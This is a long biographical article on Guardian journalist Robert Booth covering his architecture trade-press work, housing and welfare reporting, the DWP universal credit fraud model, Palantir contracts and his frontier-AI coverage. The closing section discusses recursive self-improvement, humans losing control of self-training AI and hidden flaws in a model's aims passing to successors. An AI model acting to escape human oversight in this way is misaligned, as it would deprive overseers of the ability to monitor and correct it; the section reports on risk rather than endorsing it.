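# Robert Booth: from social affairs correspondent to UK technology editor of the Guardian

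## Architecture, housing and social affairs: the career before technology

Robert Booth is a British journalist and the Guardian's UK technology editor, covering technology and technology policy in Britain. He was previously the paper's social affairs correspondent, covering housing, poverty, social care and welfare. The Orwell Foundation, a charity that awards annual prizes for political writing, credits him in a short biography with more than two decades of work on housing and homelessness. That period is long enough to include 2003, when a Robert Booth was editing Building Design, a weekly trade paper for architects.

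The editor and the Guardian reporter are very probably the same man, but this is an inference from matching names, dates and subject matter. Press Gazette's *Architectural title to blend web and print* reported in March 2006 that "Rob Booth" was giving up the editorship to freelance for national newspapers. By 2010 a Robert Booth at the Guardian was writing about a row over modern architecture in Chelsea. Counted back from 2025, when he judged one of the foundation's prizes, the two decades in its biography of him also reach into the last year or so of the editorship. A shared name can mislead on its own. British Comedy Guide's *Robert Booth*, for example, lists the Guardian reporter's articles under an actor of the same name.

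The date he joined the Guardian is also unconfirmed. He was writing for the paper by 16 April 2010, when his byline appeared on a story about the comedian John Cleese taking a £3,300 taxi ride because volcanic ash had grounded flights.

### The flat VAT campaign

Building Design (BD) went out weekly to registered architects in the UK, according to Dezeen's *Building Design magazine to close print edition*, which covered the end of the print version after 44 years. Most of its staff were journalists by trade rather than architects. The best-documented part of Booth's editorship is a campaign about tax.

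In 2003 Britain charged no value added tax (VAT), its sales tax, on new housing but 17.5% on renovations to existing homes, according to Country Life's *RICS Lobbies for VAT Change*. An owner who spent £100,000 renovating an old terrace therefore paid another £17,500 in tax, while spending the same sum on building a new house incurred none. Critics thought this rewarded people for neglecting old buildings. A flat rate on all construction would remove the difference. At 5%, the tax on either job would be £5,000.

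English Heritage (2003), the public body for historic buildings, called for equal VAT rates on 30 May, before Booth took up the idea. It argued that they would help regeneration and small businesses and shrink the black economy, as well as protect old buildings. BD launched its own campaign on 4 July under the headline "Industry demands Flat VAT".

Ministers had already turned the proposal down. On 1 July Lord McIntosh of Haringey told the House of Lords that the government had no plans to end the zero rate on new housing and so did not accept a 5% rate on all building work (Hansard, *HL Deb 01 July 2003 vol 650 c74WA*, 2003). Nine days later John Healey, a Treasury minister, told MPs that a flat rate would leave the government with "no option but to give up our zero rates", on new charity buildings as well as new homes (Hansard, *HC Deb 10 July 2003 vol 408 cc1363-5*, 2003). He added that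 most residential conversions had been charged a reduced rate since 2001, the lowest that European rules allowed. The objection was strong, because the campaign was asking ministers to put a new tax on every new house.

By the autumn the demand was more modest. Building Design's *Reform of VAT on construction* (2003), published on 21 November, asked for a 5% rate on repairs and improvements to housing and historic buildings, a few days before European finance ministers met to consider allowing such cuts. This avoided Healey's objection because new homes could keep their zero rate. It also gave up on equal tax treatment, since repairs would have cost less than before but still been taxed more than new building.

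BD addressed the appeal to Gordon Brown, then chancellor of the exchequer, and listed its supporters. Building Design's *Robert Booth*, the magazine's page of his articles, gives them as 30,000 architects, 110,000 surveyors, 13,000 builders, 200,000 businesses, two design watchdogs and BD itself. The numbers of individuals are large and round enough to look like membership totals from professional bodies, so they are better evidence of institutional backing than of how many architects felt strongly about VAT. Booth personally took the campaign's evidence to 11 Downing Street, the chancellor's official residence.

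BD's campaign to close the gap between VAT on repair and VAT on new build did not succeed. Fraser Livingstone's *Flat VAT! Flat VAT now!*, from an architecture practice that has argued the case since 2003, records later support from John Prescott, then deputy prime minister, in 2005 and from a parliamentary committee in 2006. It gives the rates after this lobbying as 20% on repair and zero on new build, a wider gap than the one BD had set out to close.

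Booth seems to have also written for the trade press while freelancing. Building's *Rob Booth* page lists pieces from the spring and summer of 2006 on the City of London's new towers and on regeneration in Sheffield, probably by the same man. In July 2007, BD published Booth's study of the rebuilt Kensington Oval cricket ground in Barbados.

### Chelsea Barracks

The best-documented example of Booth's early Guardian reporting is his coverage of a planning dispute over Chelsea Barracks that became a constitutional one. Qatari Diar, a property company owned by the Qatari state, had paid the Ministry of Defence almost £1 billion for the former army site in west London, opposite Christopher Wren's Royal Hospital. Its architect, the leading modernist Richard Rogers, designed 17 glass and steel apartment blocks.

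Prince Charles, then heir to the throne, hated the plans. In March 2009 he wrote to Sheikh Hamad bin Jassim al Thani, prime minister of Qatar and head of Qatari Diar. *Sorry for interfering, but this building is too brutal* (Milmo, 2010) described the letter after the High Court released it. The prince told the sheikh that "my heart sank" at the design, apologised for being "so interfering", proposed an alternative based on a sketch by Quinlan Terry, an architect he favoured, and urged a rethink "before it is too late". Sheikh Hamad defended the choice of Rogers. The prince also lobbied the Emir, Qatar's ruler. According to The Independent, the prince's private secretary noted afterwards that the Emir had been surprised by the designs and "said he would have them changed".

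Qatari Diar withdrew the application in June 2009, less than a week before Westminster council's planning committee was due to consider it. domain-b's *Qatari firm shelves London project on Prince Charles' objections* (2009) valued the project at £3 billion and reported that the prince had forced the company to withdraw. A new team of architects won the commission that December, as Building's *A Right royal row* (2009) recorded. The developer Christian Candy's CPC Group, Qatari Diar's former partner, then sued for £81 million, claiming that the withdrawal broke their contract.

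Covering that case in 2010, Booth wrote that it raised a serious constitutional question about whether the prince had "overstepped" his role by intervening in planning, which is supposed to be a democratic process. More than a year earlier, in April 2009, Adjaye, Burdett and colleagues (2009) had objected in *Chelsea Barracks Letter to Prince Charles* to "behind-the-scenes lobbying" that might skew an open and democratic process. Norman Foster, Zaha Hadid and Frank Gehry were among the signatories. Anthony Lester, a government adviser on constitutional reform, also criticised the prince on constitutional grounds in a Guardian interview that The New York Review of Books later quoted.

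The writer Charles Glass attacked Booth's sentence in *Prince Charles Saves Chelsea Barracks*, although he wants to abolish the monarchy. He argued that a constitutional role concerns dealings with the state, and that the prince had approached two businessmen as investors. They were free to refuse, and Sheikh Hamad at first did. By Glass's account, the prince had not put pressure on the council or its planners. Glass also doubted that there was much democracy to protect, given how freely developers, agents and landlords influence planning decisions.

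Glass is right that an applicant may withdraw a plan for any reason and that the prince overruled nobody. But the two businessmen were also a prime minister and a head of state, and the letter reached them on Clarence House paper from a future king. As a result, an elected committee never voted on the scheme. Milmo also reported that the prince had spoken to London's deputy mayor about his concerns before the plans went to the planners, which undermines Glass's account of a purely private approach. A conversation with a public official about a live planning matter is much closer to what Booth had in mind. Booth had written only that the case raised the question, but Glass replied as if Booth had answered it.

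Accounts differ on whether the prince caused the design's withdrawal. Qatari Diar told the court that planning and commercial concerns led to it. A critic in Architectural Record was sure the scheme would have survived without the prince, but considered the quarrel over style a distraction, because the developers had paid so much for the land that they needed to cram too many homes onto it. Clarence House maintained that the prince had the same right to an opinion as anybody else.

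### Social affairs

Five years later Booth was writing about Chelsea again, this time about tenants. On 5 March 2015 he reported that the housing association Affinity Sutton planned to replace 144 low-rent homes on the William Sutton Estate with luxury apartments, and that the comedian Eddie Izzard had joined the fight against the plan, denouncing a "moneyocracy". The loss of cheap housing in a rich part of London is clearly a subject for a social affairs correspondent.

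He held that title by 2019. Bridgehead Communications' *Robert Booth*, a communications firm's profile compiled from public listings, cites a notice from that year on the website of DPAC, a campaign group for disabled people. The notice gave his post and passed on his request to be put in touch with people who claimed housing benefit, council tax relief or universal credit, the main British welfare payment for people on low incomes or out of work. Live Forever Club's *Robert Booth*, a directory entry, gave the same title in August 2024, before he moved to technology.

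According to a Bridgehead Communications profile, his subjects in those years included care workers, poverty, the Covid inquiry, and the Grenfell Tower fire and its aftermath. The fire killed 72 people in a west London tower block in June 2017 and led to a long public inquiry. The profile describes this work only in general terms and does not credit Booth with any specific disclosure about Grenfell or care workers.

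The record is fuller for the Guardian's work on Covid and social care. In October 2016, ministers and officials spent three days rehearsing a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. During the Covid pandemic, the government refused every freedom of information request for the report on the exercise. The Sun ran a two-page spread based on a leaked copy on 28 April 2020, and on 7 May the Guardian published the whole report on its website, with personal details removed. Booth covered this subject, but official and press accounts of the leak credit the Guardian and name no journalists, so his involvement is unconfirmed.

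The Journal (2020), an Irish news site, quoted the report's finding that British plans were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The report also raised concerns about whether social care could provide the support the plans expected. The Guardian's accompanying article said there was no evidence that anyone had acted on the social care recommendations. Coronavirus was then spreading through care homes. In Leigh Day's *NHS doctor considers further legal action after Cygnus Exercise findings leaked*, the doctor, Moosa Qureshi, welcomed the investigation and asked why the government had ignored "clear early warning signs about care homes".

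Within a week of the leak, Dodds (2020) advised ministers to seek agreement to release the full report, in a health department memo of 14 May titled *Future handling of the report into Exercise Cygnus*. The government's lawyers put the chance of losing a freedom of information appeal at 50 to 70 per cent. The usual defence, that officials need private space to discuss their failings candidly, was weaker now that anyone could read the document, and publishing only a summary would tell the public nothing new. Besides the leak, the department was under pressure from parliamentary questions and a threatened lawsuit, and one senior minister did not object to publication as long as it did not harm future exercises.

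Dodds contradicted the substance of the Guardian's account. The memo found "no major gaps" in how the government had applied the lessons of Cygnus, and it listed planning for a surge in demand for adult social care as finished. It acknowledged that the public flu strategy still dated from 2011. The two accounts may differ because the memo assessed plans in Whitehall while the Guardian assessed readiness in care homes. The Covid inquiry, which Booth later covered, published the memo as evidence.

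### Judging the Orwell Prize

The Orwell Foundation calls Booth "award-winning" without naming an award, and Bridgehead Communications repeats the phrase. In 2025 he was a judge of the foundation's Orwell Prize for Reporting Homelessness, and the foundation published his comments on three of the shortlisted entries.

The chair of the judges, Ligia Teixeira, praised one entrant's "powerful personal stories", and another judge, Lorna Tucker, admired how well a piece was written. Booth also praised craft in MyLondon's series on rough sleeping, where he liked the mixture of writing, photography, data and graphics, and the room for "surprising angles and different tones". His other two comments focused on what the reporting did. Niall Christie of Third Force News had shown how Taylor Swift's concerts in Edinburgh affected families in temporary accommodation. The Centre for Homelessness Impact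 lists the story under a headline saying that the council had broken the law 800 times, and Booth commended Christie's persistence in holding the authorities to account for that.

The third entry was a project by Katharine Swindells of Inside Housing, a social housing magazine, that tracked how many babies and toddlers were living in temporary accommodation in every council area in the UK. The Centre for Homelessness Impact also credits the piece to the Guardian, so Booth was praising work connected to his own paper. He wrote that the project "filled a black hole in official data" and had led officials to change how they gathered their figures.

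## The move to technology: AI and data in British public life

Booth probably became the Guardian's UK technology editor in the second half of 2024. A directory still listed him as social affairs correspondent that August, and he was in the new post by December. Directories can be slow to update, so he may have moved slightly earlier. He still covered welfare as technology editor, reporting in December 2024 on an algorithm that checks people who have just applied for universal credit.

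### The universal credit algorithm

New claimants usually wait five weeks for their first universal credit payment, but they can ask for a repayable advance in the meantime. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to see every applicant face to face before paying an advance. According to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), fraud became a serious problem after the department began accepting applications online. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, counted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first 18 months, worth between £98m and £147m.

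DWP responded with several controls, including a machine learning model introduced in 2021. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that the department trained it on past claimants' data and fraud referrals. The model estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent, and any request it rates as high risk goes to a DWP employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines the payment. DWP's official record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, adds that this employee sees no risk score and does not know that the model chose the case. DWP also mixes in other requests as a control group, so that staff cannot assume every case they receive is suspicious.

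Booth's story was about the department's own test of this system. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had used a freedom of information request to obtain an 11-page fairness analysis, a statistical check of whether a system treats groups of people differently. The charity had already given evidence about the model to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending. The department then promised to publish its fairness analyses with its 2023-24 accounts, according to the charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The accounts mentioned an analysis but left out the results, according to its *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

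The released analysis dated from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* quoted its finding of a "statistically significant" disparity in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic DWP had examined: age, disability, marital status and nationality. This means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the disparities, not that they are large. DWP had not tested for race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

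The department blacked out much of the detail, so readers could not tell which age groups the model wrongly picked out more often, how it treated different nationalities, or whether disabled people fared better or worse than others. The DWP said it did this because fraudsters could use the information to get round the checks.

This kind of system can wrong one group more than another, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B ask for an advance, and 20 in each group are fraudsters. Past fraudsters often gave details typical of group A, so the model flags those details. It refers 100 people from group A and 50 from group B for checks. Ten in each group are fraudsters, so 90 honest people in group A and 40 in group B come under suspicion. An honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to be checked, although fraud is equally common in both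 groups.

DWP told the Guardian that its tool "does not replace human judgement" and that a caseworker always looks at all the available information. This is a good answer to the fear that a computer is refusing people money, but a weaker one for the 90 honest people in the example, who still have to go through a check even if staff clear them all. The check may be brief, since DWP later put the median delay at one day for people it went on to pay. It would be more serious if staff wrongly refused an advance to someone with no other money.

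Caroline Selman, a senior research fellow at the Public Law Project, accused the department of taking a "hurt first, fix later" approach by using tools whose risks it had not properly assessed. Computer Weekly also questioned the human safeguard, because the fairness analysis did not discuss people's tendency to trust computer output. Hiding the risk score from staff should reduce this problem.

In January 2024, months before Booth's story, the senior DWP official Neil Couling defended the principle of unequal treatment. He told MPs that "you have to [have] bias to catch fraudsters" and that the issue was whether the law allowed the biases in question (Williamson, *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*, 2025). He had a point, since a model that referred every group at the same rate might miss real patterns of fraud. But outsiders need the figures to judge whether a particular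 bias is lawful, and DWP was withholding them. Less than a fortnight after the Guardian's story, a minister also refused to publish the equality impact assessment DWP had made before introducing the model (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2024).

The secrecy went beyond one department. Computing's *AI bias uncovered in UK welfare system* cited reports that British public authorities were using at least 55 AI systems, while the government's official register listed nine.

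### What has happened to the system since

DWP published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in July 2025, covering the year to March 2025. It gives two ratios for each group. The first compares how often the model referred the group's requests with how often it referred those of a comparison group. The second compares how often those referrals were correct, meaning that an employee went on to refuse the advance. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

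| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

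The model failed most clearly on older claimants. It referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were correct only a little over half as often. The referral ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up just 0.1% of the data. The DWP conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

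The nationality figures are harder to interpret. Referrals of foreign nationals were correct about as often as referrals of British nationals, as one would expect if a larger share of the requests in foreign nationals' names were fraudulent. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about who they are, so this would not make real foreign claimants less honest. Even so, a request from a foreign national was more than twice as likely to end in a needless check. The department said that age was the only legally protected characteristic it could examine and that nationality was not protected, but section 9 of the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race.

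The model referred couples less often than single people, and those referrals were correct only about a quarter as often. DWP called this result good because both ratios were below 1. That was too generous, because the lower accuracy suggests that the model was poor at recognising fraud among couples. The illness figures partly resolve a question that the redactions had left open in 2024. In the later year at least, people who reported an illness were much less likely to be referred, although DWP warns that a reported illness is not the same as a disability in law.

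The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running. Campaigners disagreed. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, published the same month by the privacy group Big Brother Watch, estimated that the model had profiled around a million people in a year and reported that DWP had gone to court to keep details of its data risks secret. The department added the model to the public register in December 2025 but, by Trendall's count, withheld 17 of the entry's fields.

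Trendall also reported that DWP had told MPs the model directly saved less than £5m over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is roughly 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024-25. The department would not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool. It argued that the model found fraud about three times as well as random checks, and that its controls as a whole had prevented far more. Both claims can be true even if the model itself contributes little. Selman questioned whether such a small return justified the model.

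In July 2026 DWP sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the committee published that September as a *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In August the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry. It said in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that classified information had satisfied it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, and that European citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. The first assurance does not establish the second, because a model that is not given a person's nationality can still refer foreigners more often by using other details that tend to go with it, and DWP's own figures showed a large gap.

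That October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the results were by protected characteristic. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The word "directly" matters because the advances model refers requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. The department may soon use a similar arrangement for people already on the benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose which existing claims to review, again with staff making every decision.

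### Palantir and the NHS

In 2026 much of Booth's reporting on public services was about Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses large sets of data. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, put the total value of its deals with the British government at £992m. Palantir's work for the Israeli military and for US immigration enforcement has made it unpopular with many MPs, unions and campaigners. Journalist.net and Bridgehead Communications list the stories that follow under Booth's name without co-authors, but he may have shared some of the bylines.

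The largest of the three contracts he followed is a £330m deal for the Federated Data Platform, which connects data held across the NHS in England. In February Booth reported on officials' concerns about the deal, and in April he reported on MPs' demands to scrap it. In May he covered MPs' warnings that Palantir's access to identifiable patient data was "dangerous". By July, according to Journalist.net's summary of another of his stories, two parliamentary committees and more than 100 NHS data experts wanted the government to drop the contract. They cited weak privacy protections, mistrust among patients and clinicians, and the existence of alternatives.

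Supporters said the platform made hospitals more efficient and improved results for patients, and the government defended its performance. Booth's coverage included the company's side. According to Bridgehead Communications, he quoted Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, as well as the Liberal Democrat MP Layla Moran and a union official.

Ministers had the option to leave Palantir's NHS contract in early 2027, at the end of its first term. They were conducting a full review by June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). The review concluded that changing suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times.

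On 16 November the government announced that Palantir's NHS contract would end in March 2029. The health minister James Frith said this would give the NHS time to end its "over-dependence" on one supplier and find British replacements. A new tender will begin in late 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated the announcement, but Hegarty (2026), writing for the legal campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, complained that ministers could have ended the deal now and had instead given Palantir two more years.

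The plan depends on a British company being able to take over. That May, in an analysis of Palantir's dealings with the police, Booth had reported that experts thought British alternatives were less developed because they had lacked investment. If that is still true in 2027, the NHS may have few credible bidders.

### The Metropolitan police and the FCA

In May 2026 the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, blocked a deal under which the Metropolitan police would have paid Palantir £50m over two years for AI to automate the analysis of intelligence in criminal investigations. His office cited a serious breach of procurement rules and the risk that the force would become locked in to one supplier. Critics quoted in Booth's coverage said Palantir had a history of starting with small or free contracts and expanding from there.

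The force replied that the decision could hold back its modernisation and make it harder to maintain officer numbers during a budget shortfall. Its commissioner said London would be "less safe" (Wood, 2026, *Met chief says London will be ‘less safe’*). Palantir accused Khan of politicising procurement and sued.

There were some grounds for the accusation. In April, before the decision, Khan's spokesperson expressed concern about "using public money to support firms who act contrary to London's values". British procurement law requires public bodies to treat bidders equally, so a veto based on a company's politics would have been hard to defend. The mayor's policing office settled in October, at a reported cost to taxpayers of up to £3.3m. The office said its decision "was not based on Palantir's values or ethics" and accepted that the spokesperson's words could have given the wrong impression,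 according to *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* (Prinsley, 2026). Both sides withdrew their allegations.

The settlement did not revive the £50m contract, but Palantir can compete for the work in a new tender. The office maintained that its concerns had been about procurement rules, governance and value for money.

Palantir is nonetheless working for the force on an AI pilot focused on "integrity problems within the Met", Mosley told a London Assembly committee on 2 December. Critics of the original deal had warned about this kind of small start. Jaffer (2026) reported in *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* that Assembly members also challenged Mosley over a manifesto in which Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called some cultures "dysfunctional and regressive". Mosley answered that these were one man's political views and did not materially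 affect the software's design. Benali Hamdache, a Green member, was unconvinced and said Palantir should disown the manifesto.

In June, Booth reported a more technical objection. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, had agreed to work with Palantir, and MPs and digital rights campaigners feared that the US government could obtain the regulator's data. Their main concern was the Cloud Act, an American law that can compel US companies to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad.

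The FCA said that its data would stay encrypted and under its own control, and Palantir said that legal and technical safeguards answered the concern. Encryption is a strong defence if only the FCA can unlock the data, but a weaker one if Palantir's software has to read the data unencrypted to analyse it. Investment Week's *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship* (2026) reported that MPs on the committee questioned the regulator's leaders about the arrangement in October.

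### Children, growth zones and lobbyists

Booth has also written regularly about children online. Bridgehead Communications lists stories from autumn 2025 on tests in which an upgraded ChatGPT gave more harmful answers than its predecessor, and on research finding that a quarter of teenagers had turned to chatbots for mental health support. In 2026 he covered the government's plans for a social media ban for under-16s and a midnight-to-6am curfew that 16- and 17-year-olds could switch off. Some campaigners thought the curfew too weak.

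He reported other views alongside the campaigners'. In February 2026 he covered accusations that a child internet safety campaign had censored teenagers' speeches. He also reported that bereaved parents disagreed about the proposed ban, and he included Roblox's defence of its safeguards in his story about a complaint against the gaming platform.

In July 2026 he wrote about AI growth zones, areas where the government wants to speed up datacentre building. Journalist.net's summary of the story refers to misrepresented claims about the feasibility of major sites, including one in Lanarkshire, but does not identify who made them. Parliamentary scrutiny had also found that ministers vetted investments poorly and oversold the zones. Nearly half of the firms backed by a £500m fund for "sovereign" AI were ultimately under American control. The Scottish National party's proposed moratorium on new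 datacentres further threatened the plans, because several projects relied on Scotland's renewable energy.

The same month, the Guardian published an undercover investigation of CT Group, a lobbying firm co-founded by the former Conservative strategist Lynton Crosby. Journalist.net lists the main story and an accompanying video under Booth's name, but does not identify the reporter who went undercover. According to the Guardian, staff at the firm offered a freelance journalist £100 for each article favouring its property clients that was published in the national press, plus £500 for a roundtable. They allegedly said editors need not know the firm was involved. The articles would have criticised the Building Safety Regulator, set up after the Grenfell Tower fire, which Booth had covered in his previous post.

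The Guardian also alleged that CT Group had paid journalists to place stories that looked independent. The firm denied engaging or paying the undercover reporter and said the paper had deliberately mischaracterised events. It also said it expects journalists to follow professional standards.

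## Reporting on frontier AI and its risks

On 2 December 2025 the Guardian printed Booth's interview with Jared Kaplan, chief scientist and co-owner of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Kaplan said humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. In the opening sentence of *Ultimate risk*, Booth (2025) put the title phrase in quotation marks, attributing that description of the choice to Kaplan.

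### Recursive self-improvement

Kaplan was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little or no human work. This would probably happen gradually. At first, engineers would use a model for tasks such as writing some of the next model's code. Later, the model would take over whole tasks, such as running experiments, while people chose what to try and checked the results. Eventually, a model would be as good at building AI as the company's best engineers, and the company could run a huge number of copies of it.

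Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that a million AIs could then work in parallel, day and night, on the next generation. That generation would be even better at building AI, he said, and its makers could use it to work on the one after.

AI that builds its own successor might lead to runaway progress, but it need not, as some invented figures show. Suppose a human team takes 12 months to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next. The following generations take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole series, however long, takes less than two years. But if each generation is also twice as hard to build as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and every generation takes 12 months. A shortage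 of chips could slow progress in the same way.

Companies already use AI to train AI in a more limited way called distillation, in which a large model trains a smaller one until their abilities roughly match. Futurism, covering Booth's interview, distinguished this from Kaplan's worry about systems that make large leaps in ability without human intervention.

Kaplan thought self-training might set off a beneficial burst of progress, often called an intelligence explosion, or might be the moment when people lost control. He was optimistic about keeping AI aligned with human interests, but he called allowing self-training "an extremely high-stakes decision", explaining that "once no one's involved in the process, you don't really know".

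He asked whether people would lose control of the systems and whether they would even know what the systems were doing. The second question matters even if people keep control, because a company that can switch off its AI still has to know when to do so. A flaw in one model's aims could also pass to its successor without anyone being able to notice.

Kaplan's date is still at least three years away, so it is too early to know whether he was right. By December 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, which brought the choice he described closer.

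### The race in Silicon Valley

While Kaplan spoke of a choice for humanity, Booth's other long piece that week was about a handful of companies rushing to control AI. *The $2.8tn race to seize control of AI* (Booth, 2025), printed the day before the interview, begins on the 8.49am train through Silicon Valley, where young people were writing code on laptops as instructions from their bosses appeared on the screens.

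Booth described them as "foot soldiers" in a global push for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI at least as capable as highly qualified humans. Such AI could presumably do the work of highly qualified AI engineers, so achieving AGI would also make recursive self-improvement possible. Booth wrote that the companies were competing with China as well as with each other. Any company that decided against letting its systems train themselves would therefore have to worry that a rival would go ahead.

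The military metaphor and the remark that the commuters had "no time to enjoy the view" are Booth's own, and both suggest some unease about the pace. The Guardian Weekly reprinted the piece on 12 December as *'It's much too fast' The race to create the ultimate AI* (Booth, 2025). According to its summary, the goal could change humanity "or potentially even destroy it". That is a much stronger statement, but weak evidence of what Booth thinks, since editors usually write headlines and summaries. The complaint about speed in the headline is a quotation.

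### Jack Clark's forecasts

Booth may have shared some of the bylines on the 2026 stories below, as with his Palantir coverage. In May he reported on a lecture at Oxford University by Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic. The lecture was titled "Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not", according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic*. Booth's headline was about Clark's prediction that AI would help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year.

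Clark made several other forecasts in the lecture. *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*, by an audience member, softanimalsiyer, records a timeline that Clark showed on screen. In a comment under the notes, someone who appears to be Clark calls them accurate. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) repeats further predictions from the Guardian's report.

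| Clark's forecast | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good at biology and reliably advances science | November 2026 | Date has passed, but the forecast has no clear test |
| AI helps make a Nobel-level discovery | By May 2027 | Open |
| Companies run by AI earn millions | By about November 2027 | Open |
| Two-legged robots assist workers | By May 2028 | Open |
| AI designs its own successor | By the end of 2028 | Open |

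The Nobel forecast will be hard to judge even when its deadline arrives. In softanimalsiyer's record of Clark's timeline, a joint team of humans and AI wins the prize itself in April 2027. The press version predicts a discovery good enough for a prize, which is more sensible because the Nobel committees announce their prizes in October and often reward work that is decades old. But people could argue for years over whether a given discovery qualifies. There is also no Nobel Prize in mathematics, one of AI's strongest subjects.

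The forecast must also mean more than scientists using AI as a tool, because that has already happened. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Clark put the odds that AI could do research and development entirely on its own before 2029 at more than 60%, as reported in X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts AI-assisted Nobel discovery within a year* (2026), which cited Axios. This fits Kaplan's date of 2030 for a choice about self-training, which would be pressing if AI had that ability by 2028.

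His main evidence was the past trend. He showed the audience the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines tests of AI models to compare them over time, and argued that performance had risen with the resources companies put in. The trend is a reasonable basis for expecting more progress, but not for predicting the month in which a particular ability will appear. Clark said that the abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model that had exposed severe flaws in software, had shocked people inside the company. If developers cannot foresee what their next model will do, their longer-range forecasts should have wide margins of error.

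Clark also described how Anthropic already works, citing one person who worked with nine AI systems on AI safety research. He said staff keep speeding up whichever parts of the work AI does slowly, and in time the people themselves become the "weak link". Kaplan's decision therefore looks less like a single moment, because a company could remove people one task at a time, each time for a good practical reason, without ever formally deciding to let AI train itself.

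Clark told the audience that AI "has a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet". He said it would be good to slow AI development if there were an elegant way to do it, but that commercial and geopolitical rivalry made a global slowdown very unlikely. softanimalsiyer was not convinced, arguing that the computing power behind AI, unlike carbon emissions, comes from a few chip factories and datacentres, so regulators could count it. The notes suggest a limit of 10^25 calculations for training a model. The leading models probably passed that level years ago, so such a limit would now mean stopping work on them, and it would need agreement between the same rivals Clark was referring to. But the point about counting is a good one, because governments could check whether others were keeping to an agreement.

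Booth reported that Clark warned of existential risk and drew a comparison with the world's failure to prepare for pandemics. He also cited experts who feared that relying on AI would weaken people's thinking, and reported concerns about how few companies control the most advanced models.

Kaplan and Clark have a financial interest in people believing that AI will soon be enormously powerful. Anthropic was worth $180bn when Booth interviewed Kaplan, and nearly $1tn by the time of the lecture, according to softanimalsiyer. Leahy wants governments to make building superintelligence a crime, and he dismisses the risk ratings that AI companies publish as "marketing". Yet he describes recursive self-improvement much as Kaplan does, and says that many companies aim to achieve it within a couple of years or even months. It is harder to dismiss the two Anthropic founders as salesmen when such a hostile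 critic agrees with them.

### Google DeepMind's staff and military AI

On 20 May, the day of Clark's lecture, Google DeepMind responded to British employees who wanted it to recognise their unions. Their main grievance was military work. The Pentagon had reached agreements with seven AI companies, including Google, for "lawful use" of their technology, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026), and hundreds of Google employees had signed an open letter condemning the deal. Booth reported that staff were also worried about the Israeli government's use of Google's AI, and that the company had relaxed its restrictions on harmful weapons and surveillance.

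Earlier that month, Booth had covered a related case in which a former DeepMind engineer told an employment tribunal that Google had sacked him unfairly after he distributed flyers against its work for Israel and urged colleagues to join a union. Foxglove, which later criticised the extension of Palantir's NHS contract, supported the claim. Google denied dismissing him for his views and said its policies supported open discussion.

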